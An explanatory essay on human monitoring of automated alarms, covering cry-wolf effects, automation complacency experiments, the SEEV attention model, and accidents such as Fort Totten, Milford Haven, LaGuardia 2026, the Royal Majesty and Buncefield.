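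*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. This could be a cry-wolf effect, but an alert may also need no response because the conflict has resolved itself or the controller has already dealt with it. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested for the effect using radar tracks from 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, or more cases of aircraft coming too close together. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

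A likely reason is that controllers mainly watch the radar and use the alert as a backup, so they can check an alert against the raw data without having to trust it. However, a comparison of five facilities would probably miss a small cry-wolf effect, and some systems have false-alert rates far above 47%. Experts who reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from a West African air traffic system, recorded over 11 months, classified 313 as false (*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024)). That is less than one alert a day, so the alerts rarely interrupt controllers, but controllers there have almost no reason to believe the next one. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* suggests that controllers may also come to disregard other warnings that share a sound with the false alerts.

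Car drivers tolerate unnecessary alarms better if they can see the cause. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator with one of three collision warning systems or none. One system was always right. Another also sounded at random, and a third also sounded for visible events that needed no action, such as a parking car straightening up. With each of the other two systems, drivers needed to act on only 5 of 17 alarms.

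Drivers braked after 82% of the alarms with a visible cause and 35% of the random ones. Because a visible cause also gives drivers something to brake for, their responses to four real hazards during the same drive are a fairer comparison. Drivers whose false alarms had a visible cause braked more often than any other group, including the one with the accurate system. Those who had heard random alarms slowed down less and swerved more. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.8 for the system whose false alarms had a visible cause, 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the random one.

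Lees and Lee suggest that an alarm with a visible cause helps drivers learn what the system detects, even when they don't need the warning, whereas a random alarm does not. Even so, distracted drivers released the accelerator sooner with the random system than with no system. The drive lasted only 27 minutes and included about one alarm per mile, compared with about one per 100 miles in an earlier road trial. The study therefore doesn't show whether drivers would put up with frequent unnecessary alarms for months.

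### Fort Totten, 2009

Washington's Metrorail detects trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal through a section of rail. A train's wheels divert the signal, and the system marks the section as occupied. It then sets the speed of following trains to keep them apart. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), one circuit near Fort Totten station had missed almost every train for five days.

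Moving trains normally had enough momentum to carry them through the faulty section. On 22 June 2009, train 214 entered it at about 25 mph, well below the permitted 45 mph, and stopped entirely inside it. The control system registered the section as empty and sent the following train, number 112, a command to proceed. The operator of train 112 applied the emergency brake when the stopped train came into view around a curve, but too late to prevent a collision. Nine people died, including the operator, and ambulances took 52 to hospital.

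Software in the control centre raised an alarm when a track circuit's readings did not match train movements. Each week it produced about 5,000 alarms for circuits that seemed wrongly occupied and 3,000 for circuits that seemed wrongly vacant, an average of nearly 50 an hour. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits produced most of these alarms. Several came from the area around Fort Totten in the five days before the collision.

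Many of the alarms were false only in a limited sense, because some circuits really were faulty and switched between vacant and occupied when no train was there. But the controllers' job was to direct trains, not repair circuits. There were so many of these alarms that the transit authority classed them as minor and, in effect, switched off much of the warning system. The computer acknowledged and deleted any alarm that a controller left for 60 seconds, and the circuit's symbol on the screen could return to normal without anyone acting.

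The NTSB thought that so many alarms would have left controllers "thoroughly desensitized" to circuit faults. It inferred this from the number of alarms, and found that nobody had made clear how controllers should respond to them. The accident is therefore better evidence that the organisation had stopped using its alarms than that individual controllers showed a cry-wolf effect. Controllers could not have prevented the collision at the last moment, because their screens did not track trains accurately through a faulty section. The useful response would have been to find and repair the circuit during the preceding five days. The transit authority had developed a better circuit test after a near collision in 2005. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's case study *Safety Culture Communicator* (2011) notes that this test would have identified the faulty circuit if used throughout the system.

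### Milford Haven, 1994

Too many alarms can overwhelm operators even when the alarms are true. On 24 July 1994, a storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and staff shut down all but one unit that morning. A Belgian government note, the Direction risques chimiques' *Explosion et incendies*, traces that unit's trouble to a low-level alarm that led several valves to close a few hours before the explosion. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut although the control room's display showed it as open. Liquid kept accumulating, and several columns and tanks overfilled.

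*Better Alarm Handling*, a guidance sheet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which investigated the explosion, reports that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before it, or about one every 2.4 seconds. This problem differs from the cry-wolf effect because an operator who has stopped believing alarms can start checking them again, but nobody can check 25 a minute. Probability matching or any other rule for choosing which alarms to answer would not help much either, because reading the messages alone takes more time than the operators have.

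Raw data could not help the operators as they had helped the students with the miss-prone aid. The displayed valve position was wrong, and the HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also faults the control-room displays for giving no overview of the process. With an overview, the operators might have seen that liquid was entering part of the unit and not leaving it. Without one, they had to work this out from individual readings while the alarms kept coming, and the staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

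## Why operators miss what no alarm reports

The operators at Milford Haven had more alarms than they could read, but supervising a machine is usually much quieter. The alarm panel stays dark for hours while the automation works normally and the operator does other work. If something then goes wrong that the alarm does not detect, the evidence is often on a gauge that the operator has stopped reading, or has read without taking in.

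### Monitoring alongside other tasks

Early laboratory work gave little support to the worry about complacency. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) tested people whose only task was to monitor a simulated air traffic display, with or without a computer's help, and found little sign that the help made them complacent.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested people who had to monitor automation while doing other tasks. Forty participants flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either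 about 88% or 56%. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

When the routine's reliability stayed constant, participants caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% when its reliability varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When the experimenters removed the tracking and fuel tasks, participants caught about 97% regardless of the routine's reliability, so they could evidently recognise malfunctions when they had nothing else to do.

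Doing other tasks at the same time lowers detection even without automation. People who did all three tasks by hand caught a little over 70% of malfunctions, according to Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. The drop from that rate to 33% is the better measure of the constant routine's effect.

The constant groups included people whose automated routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so high reliability cannot be the whole explanation. People may have no prompt to reconsider how often they check a machine that behaves the same way throughout. Reliability does matter, though. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who monitored by hand.

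Even the more reliable routine missed a malfunction about every five minutes, far more often than real equipment fails. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in 1996 by including only one failure in a half-hour session. People who had other tasks missed it more often than people with a simple monitoring task, and misses were more likely late in the session than early. The design is realistic, but each participant supplies only one hit or miss, so measuring an effect precisely takes many participants.

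These comparisons don't show whether people would have missed the same events without an aid. In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, the aided group missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided group missed 3% of the same events. The scoring was lenient, since any response, right or wrong, counted as noticing. A gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away at the wrong moment could miss the event entirely.

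The aid still helped by the experiment's own measure. Aided students responded correctly to 83.0 of the 88 events it announced correctly, and unaided students to 71.9. The aided students lost about two correct responses on the unannounced events and about four more by following wrong prompts, finishing with 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided students. This total counts every event equally. If each unannounced event had mattered five times as much as an announced one, the extra misses would have cancelled the gain on the announced events. An alarm's misses often matter more, because a fault its designers did not foresee may also be one for which the operator has no procedure.

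Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, found the same trade-off in experienced controllers. In a simulation of airspace where controllers shared decisions with pilots, an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload when it was accurate. When the aid was imperfect, controllers detected one conflict better without it. Eye tracking suggested why. Merritt and colleagues report that people who missed the automation's error had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process than people who caught it.

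The usual explanation for why operators check less is that they come to trust a system that works, and checking begins to seem pointless. Some studies have found that people who trust an aid more monitor it less effectively. But Skitka's aided students missed events even though they underrated the aid, thinking that it announced only 81% of events. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would check various automated systems in imagined busy situations. Attitudes towards monitoring correlated with the answers at about 0.4 and improved predictions beyond what general trust in machines could provide. The study measured intentions, not actual checking.

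Operators who pay less attention to a gauge do not always do better at their other work. In Skitka's study, students with an automated aid did no better on the tracking task than students without one, and found the session just as difficult.

### What attracts a look

In the 1960s John Senders used a theorem from communications engineering to explain how often people look at an instrument. Reconstructing a signal whose highest frequency is W cycles per second requires at least 2W samples per second, so a needle that swings quickly needs more looks than one that drifts. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) recounts how Senders had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. The students looked at a dial 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, close to the theory. In later experiments with six dials, the rate was 0.18 + 0.61W, which meant people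 looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as they needed to and at the fastest about half as often as they needed to.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and their results closely resembled those of Senders. They also found that the students' chance of looking at a dial depended on where its needle was and how fast it was moving, rather than on a fixed schedule.

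People in these experiments did not neglect the slow dials, but watching dials was their only task, as it was in the single-task sessions where people caught 97% of malfunctions. An operator with other work has more reason to skip a needle that rarely moves, and automatic control keeps needles still. While the tank's controller compensates for a weakening pump by opening the valve further, the gauge stays at 70 and does not draw the operator's attention.

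An operator may look at an instrument often even if it isn't important. Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings and used the number of looks at each instrument as a measure of its importance. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, later suggested that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments that moved most.

Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined these influences in a model called **SEEV**, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form,

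attraction of a place = salience − effort + expectancy + value

where each term has its own weight. Salience is how far something stands out from its background, and effort is how much the eyes and head must move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the viewer thinks something will change there, and value is how much it matters to see the change. The tank operator might face the following choices.

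| Possible target of a look | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch that the operator is mixing by hand | High | Low | High | Moderate |
| Light that flashes with the alarm | High | Low | Low | High |
| Gauge that has crept from 70 to 74 | Low | Moderate | Low | High |
| Valve opening further than usual | Low | High, if on another screen | Low | High, if the operator knows what it means |
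| Alarm light that should be on but is not | None | Low | Low | High |

The operator looks mostly at the mixing because it rates highly on nearly every factor that guides attention. The alarm light can interrupt because its salience makes up for low expectancy. Only the gauge's value draws the operator to it, and a good alarm reduces that value because the operator has less to lose by not looking when the alarm covers the same hazard. A missing signal is even harder to notice because an unlit lamp looks the same whether the tank is safe or the alarm has failed. To notice it, the operator must already expect a signal at a particular time and check for it.

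The model has predicted where pilots look well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots spread their gaze across a simulated 747 cockpit. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended the model to predict whether pilots notice unexpected events, such as an obstructed runway or a warning light on the panel, and compared its predictions with the results of 25 simulator studies. The predicted miss rates correlated with the observed ones at 0.73 and came within 14 percentage points of them in each of six conditions. This is encouraging, but the test was small.

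Pilots missed 48% of events that were the first surprise of the experiment and 29% of later ones. The miss rate for events outside the window fell from 50% for first surprises to 23% for later ones, while the rate for events inside the cockpit stayed at 41%. The 50% may be too high for ordinary flying, because many of the studies behind it used a compelling flight-path display that drew pilots' eyes down into the cockpit. The fall to 23% fits the model's expectancy term, but the cockpit figures do not, and the paper gives no simple reason why one surprise should make pilots better at noticing events outside but not inside.

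### Looking without noticing

Operators can miss problems even when the automated system's readings are where they are already looking. In 1997, Duley and colleagues laid the monitoring task over the tracking task, so that a person's eyes were on both at once. Another group moved the monitoring task to the centre of the screen. According to Merritt and colleagues, neither change got rid of complacency. The participants were looking in the right place, but their attention was still on the manual task.

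Pilots who use a head-up display have a similar problem. The display projects flight data onto glass in the pilot's line of sight, so the pilot can read it while looking outside. In the simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots with a head-up display missed 36% of unexpected events outside the window, and pilots without one missed 27%.

*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) describes how people can miss things they have looked at. The eyes rest on one point for about a quarter of a second before moving on. In that time, a person could identify any one object in the region around that point, but not all of them. If the region holds 17 items and people process 20 items a second, they process four or five before the eyes move, and no more than about 12 even at the highest rate researchers propose. They have still looked at all 17 and feel as though they have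 seen them.

What people are looking for determines which items they process. In one experiment, observers counted passes between players in a ball game, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the middle. Radiologists searching a lung scan for small white nodules may miss a gorilla shape that an experimenter has inserted, because they are focusing on small white things. Drivers are also less likely to see motorcycles where motorcycles are uncommon.

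A vague target is harder to find than a specific one. When Wolfe and colleagues' observers searched the same display for particular objects, such as one shoe, and for any member of a category, such as any animal, they missed many more of the category members. The researchers propose that the visual system stops processing an item if evidence about it accumulates too slowly, and that it takes longer to establish that something is an animal than that it is the shoe. An operator who scans a panel to see whether anything is wrong is searching for a very broad category, and is less likely to register a tank reading of 74 than someone checking whether the tank is above 72. This extension to control rooms is plausible, but the experiment used photographs of objects and did not test it.

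The operator's mind may also wander. Gouraud and colleagues report estimates that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time thinking about something unrelated to what they are doing. In a simulated approach to landing, pilots' minds wandered more under higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system, and they did not use the time that automation freed to plan ahead. In another experiment, described in a UC Santa Barbara news release, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had 16 airline pilots monitor a routine simulated flight. Continuous monitoring tired the pilots. Interruptions broke the monotony but caused lapses, and the pilots' minds also wandered when nothing interrupted them.

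Complacency could cause mind wandering, since an operator who expects no trouble has attention to spare. Gouraud and colleagues point out that mind wandering could also come first and lead the operator to check less. They cite a study of incident reports by Mosier and colleagues. Among the incidents that analysts had already picked out as likely cases of over-reliance on automation, 77% probably involved a failure of vigilance, but this doesn't show whether complacency or mind wandering came first.

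### Is rare checking a fault?

Moray and Inagaki objected to calling any of this complacency. In a 2000 passage quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they wrote that the claim "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several things to watch must leave each of them unwatched part of the time, and the more reliable a system is, the less often an operator needs to check it. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency, because even an operator on the best possible schedule will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a system fails.

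The tank shows how large the effect of a reliable alarm on that schedule can be. Suppose each look at the gauge costs N, the alarm misses overheatings at a rate of u per hour, and damage mounts at L per hour while an overheating goes unseen. Looking every T hours costs N/T per hour. An unseen overheating lasts T/2 on average before the next look, which costs u × L × T/2 per hour. The total is lowest when

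T = √(2N / (u × L))

If each look costs $5 and one overheating occurs in 1,000 eight-hour shifts, as before, and damage mounts at $1 million an hour, an operator with no alarm should look about every 17 minutes. With an alarm that catches 95% of overheatings, the best interval is about 76 minutes. The operator is right to look less often, but an overheating that the alarm misses will then go unseen for 38 minutes on average.

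This defence applies better to a reliable plant than to the laboratory. In the 1993 experiment, even the better routine missed a malfunction about every five minutes, and participants were supposed to catch these misses. Rarely checking for them was a poor strategy unless participants thought the tracking and fuel tasks mattered far more.

A direct way to answer Moray is to calculate the best schedule and compare people with it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation with one automated task, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In this model, the best schedule was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had higher penalties for their monitoring than others did, which looks like complacency.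 But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make it worse. The tank calculation gives a different best schedule for each level of reliability, so the model's finding of a single best schedule must depend on how it assigns penalties, and so does its judgment of complacency.

*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) tests how well people monitor automation without needing an exact schedule of how often they should look. Its 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The least reliable display failed six times as often as the most reliable, so an efficient monitor would have looked at it more. The participants divided their gaze about equally among the three, and they overlooked the automation's misses far more often than its false alarms.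 People may form a single impression of a whole system and use it to decide how often to check each part. If so, a few very reliable instruments could lead an operator to check a poor one too seldom, and Moray's argument would not justify that.

Merritt and colleagues point out that some researchers infer complacency only when an operator misses a failure. Researchers who used a simulated life-support system avoided this by setting in advance the minimum checks an operator needed to make.

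Whether it is rational to check rarely depends on the value of the time each look takes. If the gauge stood beside the tank operator and each look took five cents' worth of time, the best interval between checks with the alarm would fall from 76 minutes to under eight. Duley's result limits how much this can help, because the calculation assumes that an operator who looks at a gauge reading 74 will notice the reading.

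## Accidents in which no warning came

An operator who seldom checks a gauge relies on the alarm to catch any problem between checks. Accident investigators have described what can happen when the alarm cannot detect the fault. Protective systems gave no warning as the hazard developed at LaGuardia airport, on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, at the Buncefield fuel depot and in two Ford cars being driven hands-free. In every case, though, someone could have seen or heard other cues.

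### LaGuardia, March 2026

Late on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing in New York hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died and 39 people went to hospital. The truck, call sign Truck 1, was one of seven vehicles responding to another aircraft's emergency. The table uses the timings in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), which puts the collision at about 23:37:24.

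| Time | Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | 137 | The tower clears the jet to land on runway 4 |
| 23:36:51 | 33 | Red lights come on where taxiway D meets the runway; Truck 1 is standing 460 feet from the runway |
| 23:37:04 | 20 | The controller clears Truck 1 and the vehicles behind it to cross; the jet is 130 feet up and 4,400 feet from the crossing |
| 23:37:07 | 17 | Truck 1 reads back the clearance and starts to move |
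| 23:37:12 | 12 | The controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then immediately tells Truck 1 to stop |
| 23:37:17 | 7 | The jet's main wheels touch down; Truck 1 has passed the holding line at about 24 mph |
| 23:37:20 | 4 | The controller again tells Truck 1 to stop; it is just over 100 feet from the runway at 29 mph |
| 23:37:21 | 3 | The red lights go out |
| 23:37:22 | 2 | Truck 1 enters the runway at 30 mph |

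LaGuardia's surveillance system, ASDE-X, should sound an alarm in the tower when it predicts a collision on the ground. It gave no alert that night, although it had not broken down. None of the seven vehicles carried a transponder, a device that transmits a vehicle's identity and position, so the system had to find them by radar. They were waiting close together, and their radar echoes kept merging and separating. The display showed two targets instead of seven. Without a reliable track for Truck 1 to compare with the jet's, the system predicted no conflict. Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari had recommended measuring detection separately for geometries of this kind, such as a bunched convoy.

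The same system did warn the truck's crew. It switches on the red runway entrance lights whenever an aircraft is about to land, which requires it to track only the aircraft. The lights came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck to cross and stayed on until the truck had nearly reached the runway. They then went out, as designed, two or three seconds before the aircraft reached the crossing, so unlit lights do not always mean that the runway is clear.

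Other people also had cues. The jet's cockpit voice recorder picked up the truck's request and the controller's clearance, so the pilots could have heard both, but the recording cannot show whether they took them in while landing. The driver of another vehicle in the convoy saw the jet and called "stop stop stop" over the radio. Truck 1 had a tablet that showed nearby aircraft and vehicles and could alert the crew when they approached a runway, but it could not predict a collision.

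The controller noticed the conflict without an alert, within about ten seconds of giving the clearance. The truck was still at least 300 feet from the runway and moving slowly enough to stop. But the firefighter who operated the truck's water turret recalled hearing "stop stop stop" without knowing who it was for. When he heard the truck's call sign with it, he noticed that they had entered the runway. A crew that holds a clearance can easily assume such a call is for someone else.

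An alert in the tower might have gained only a few seconds, because the truck began to move 17 seconds before the impact. A display showing all seven vehicles might have helped more if it had kept the controller from giving the clearance. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said investigators still had to work out whether an alert could have prevented the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reported that in May 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had urged airports with such systems to fit vehicles with transponders. Fortune (2026) reported in late April that LaGuardia's emergency vehicles now had trackers.

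The preliminary report does not assign a cause. One controller in the tower was coordinating the emergency while the other, who cleared the truck, was transmitting on both the runway and ground frequencies. The NTSB described two controllers as consistent with the normal schedule for that shift. But in late August 2026 a government official told the Associated Press that two more controllers, whose shifts ran past the time of the crash, had gone home about an hour early (NDTV, *2 LaGuardia Air Traffic Controllers Left Work Early Before Crash*). The FAA was seeking to discipline them and might fire them. The NTSB declined to comment, and its final report is likely to appear in 2027.

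### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cues at LaGuardia came within about half a minute, while the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a day and a half to notice theirs. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. It ran aground near Nantucket the next evening, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

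The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the navigation error to a cable that came loose from the ship's GPS antenna about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and measured speed. These estimates did not account for wind or current. For the next 33 hours, an east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship off its track while the receiver showed it on course.

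The receiver signalled the change with chirps lasting one second in total and then displayed the letters SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read that marker. The autopilot's designers had expected a receiver with no satellite position to send blank data, but this one sent estimates with the same label as satellite positions. The receiver also had an unused connection for an external alarm.

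The autopilot had a loud alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. But both estimates now came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed no matter how far the ship drifted. The radar map and the positions that the officers plotted on the paper chart every hour also depended on the GPS receiver, so the displays they normally used all agreed.

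The officers had some reason to trust the alarm. In the past, when the ship's structure or tall buildings blocked the satellite signals, the map had jumped on the radar screen and the alarm had usually sounded. The company moved the antenna in February 1995 to prevent this, and left its cable exposed on the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked. Nobody established what pulled the cable loose. The alarm's good record came from failures in which the position jumped, but after the cable came loose the error grew gradually.

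The echo sounder, which measures the depth of water under the ship, had an alarm that the officers normally set to sound at 3 metres. On this voyage it was still on zero, the setting for harbours. The NTSB thought that at the usual setting the alarm might have alerted them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

Several other cues were available on the way.

| Time | Cue | Who could notice it | Response |
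|---|---|---|---|
| From about 12:52 on 9 June | SOL and DR on the GPS display | Every officer who plotted a position | None of them reported seeing it |
| 18:45 to 19:20 on 10 June | A radar target where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should be | Chief officer | He took it for that buoy, but sun glare kept him from seeing it |
| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights to port | Both lookouts, who told the second officer | He acknowledged the reports and did nothing more |
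| 20:42 | A fishing boat's radio call to a cruise ship at the true position | Anyone listening on the distress channel | No reply that investigators could confirm |
| About 21:20 | No sign of the second buoy | Second officer | He told the captain that he had seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead | Port lookout, who told the second officer | He acknowledged it and did nothing more |
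| 22:20 | The ship veered sharply | Everyone on the bridge | He took over the steering; the ship grounded at 22:25 |

The first buoy was probably one about 15 miles from the buoy the chief officer expected, and it happened to appear at the right time and place. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the traffic lanes.

Independent raw data were available throughout from the ship's Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land. After the grounding, it showed the correct position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, since by then the ship must have been many miles from its GPS position. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

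The NTSB gave four probable causes: the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated features of the bridge, the company's failure to train them properly, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. It also criticised international training and equipment standards. The analysis addresses Wiener and Curry's question about operators who use a backup warning as their main means of detecting trouble. The officers relied only on the position alarm, which was the backup to the primary signs of a GPS failure, SOL and DR. The NTSB compared this with the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet in Michigan, whose crew had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats.

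### Buncefield, 2005

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had seen only brief GPS failures, and fewer of them since the antenna was moved. At Buncefield, a fuel depot north-west of London, the gauge on one petrol tank stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, according to *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the Competent Authority, Britain's safety and environmental regulators.

At 18:50 on 10 December, petrol began flowing through a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 03:05 the gauge stuck and the control-room display stopped rising. The tank had three alarms for successively higher levels, but all three relied on the gauge, so none could sound.

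A separate switch higher in the tank should have closed the valves and sounded an alarm whatever the gauge read. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not explained this, and the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering. They left it off, so the lever could drop into a position that disabled the switch, and nobody in the control room knew.

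By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof of the tank. A vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across, and drivers and passers-by noticed it before the staff did. The cloud exploded just after somebody pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, possibly because the firewater pump made a spark when it started. More than 40 people were injured but nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

The best cue before the Buncefield overflow was that the displayed level in tank 912 did not change. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the filling rate as 550 cubic metres an hour, so the level should have risen by nearly a fifth of the tank's capacity in two hours. A working gauge would have stayed flat only if fuel was leaving as fast as it arrived. To notice the problem, a supervisor had to know that the tank was filling and compare at least two readings of its level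 taken at different times.

Each of these steps was difficult. The supervisors had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline. Two pipelines were delivering unleaded petrol that night, and the supervisors seem to have confused which one was filling which tank. Road tankers could draw fuel from a tank while it filled, which could also explain a flat reading. Data for all the tanks appeared on a single screen, and the window for tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors.

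The supervisors controlled filling by waiting for the alarms, and sometimes let the level pass the upper alarms because storage was short. They knew the gauge stuck and often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They did not always log the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Howard (2013) notes in *The Buncefield Incident* that the gauge was working each time one of the contractor's engineers left, which made the problem look solved, but then it stuck again.

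The regulators put the underlying blame on management, citing poor fault logging, no proper procedure for filling tanks, too little engineering support and 12-hour shifts that, with overtime, could total 84 hours a week. All five companies charged pleaded guilty or were convicted. The judge described their "more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety".

### Two BlueCruise crashes, 2024

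BlueCruise, Ford's partially automated driving system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road. Two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles within nine days of each other. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, CNN) reports the NTSB's findings from a hearing on 31 March 2026.

On 24 February 2024, one of the Fords hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB thought that a navigation system had probably distracted the Ford's driver. It suspected that the Honda's driver was impaired, which may help explain why the car had stopped there. On 3 March, the other Ford was speeding on a motorway in Philadelphia when it hit two stationary vehicles, killing both of their drivers. The Ford's driver was intoxicated and using a phone,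 and cannabis may have worsened the impairment.

In both crashes, neither the driver nor the automation braked or steered away, and the cars gave no warning of the stopped vehicles ahead. Those vehicles were the main cue, and the drivers could have seen them only by watching the road. The cars' system for detecting distracted drivers also let glances away from the road go undetected. A driver who looks away several times without a prompt may take that as a sign that looking away is acceptable.

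The NTSB named the drivers' over-reliance as a contributing factor in both crashes. It also criticised how Ford had implemented the system and the lack of federal rules. Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

Over-reliance is harder to separate from other causes in these crashes than on the *Royal Majesty*. A drunk, speeding driver using a phone may well hit a stationary car even without automation. The automation may have made the crash more likely by letting him drive longer without paying attention, or he may have used it because he felt unfit to drive. It may also have prevented earlier mistakes, such as drifting out of his lane. The San Antonio crash is a clearer example of distraction, but people also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars. The finding that the driver monitoring was weak depends less on the drivers'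 motives, because investigators can compare where a driver looked with what the monitor detected.

### Hindsight and the charge of complacency

In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) challenged the verdict on the *Royal Majesty* by retelling the voyage from the crew's point of view. They objected to phrases such as "failed to recognise" and "numerous opportunities", which depend on knowing how the voyage ended. The same objection applies to "complacency", although the NTSB's verdict used "overreliance" instead. Listing what the officers should have done does not explain why they acted as they did.

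Lützhöft and Dekker first criticize the display. The receiver showed SOL and DR for 33 hours, but in letters about a sixth of the size of the position figures. It was on a chart table at the back of the bridge, behind a curtain. Officers went there to read a position, and the receiver still showed one. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish available data from data that people can observe, and by that standard the receiver was badly designed. The chirp probably came during the busy hour after departure, when noise on the bridge could have drowned it out.

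They also argue that most of what the officers did was reasonable given what they knew. The chief officer thought he had checked the GPS against a buoy. The second officer switched the radar from a 12-mile to a 6-mile range, which is normal practice near land but hid Nantucket from him. The captain came to the bridge several times, looked at the plotted positions and changed nothing, and his officers may have taken that as confirmation. None of them had served on a ship with an integrated bridge system before, and the company had not bought the manufacturer's training.

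This explains the missed letters better than "deficient monitoring" does, but Lützhöft and Dekker overstate their criticism of the NTSB. They say that investigators end up blaming the crew's motivation, yet two of the four probable causes concern training and design. Their account is weakest on the second buoy. They suggest that when the second officer told the captain he had seen it, he may have meant only that the ship had passed its position. The officer testified that he had not seen it, that the GPS showed the ship on track, and that perhaps the radar had not picked the buoy up. Whatever he meant, he did not tell the captain that he had missed the buoy, which was an important cue.

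Parasuraman and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that complacency has experimental support. The NTSB cited their 1993 experiment, in which people busy with other tasks overlooked most of the malfunctions missed by an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant. The experimenters fixed the malfunctions and the scoring in advance and treated everyone in a group alike, so knowledge of the outcome could not bias the result. The experiment shows that "complacency" can describe something measurable, but not that a particular officer was complacent. Its frequent malfunctions also make it a poor model of a GPS receiver that had worked well for more than three years.

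Part of the disagreement comes from the word "over-reliance". In its common sense, the officers over-relied on the position alarm because it could not detect a loose cable. But so would anyone who used the alarm that day, however careful, so the term describes a mismatch between their reliance and the alarm's abilities without showing that the officers were at fault. Fault depends on what they could have known, and the NTSB thought they probably did not know about the alarm's limitation. The same distinction matters at Buncefield, where the supervisors could not have known about the missing padlock but did know that the gauge stuck.

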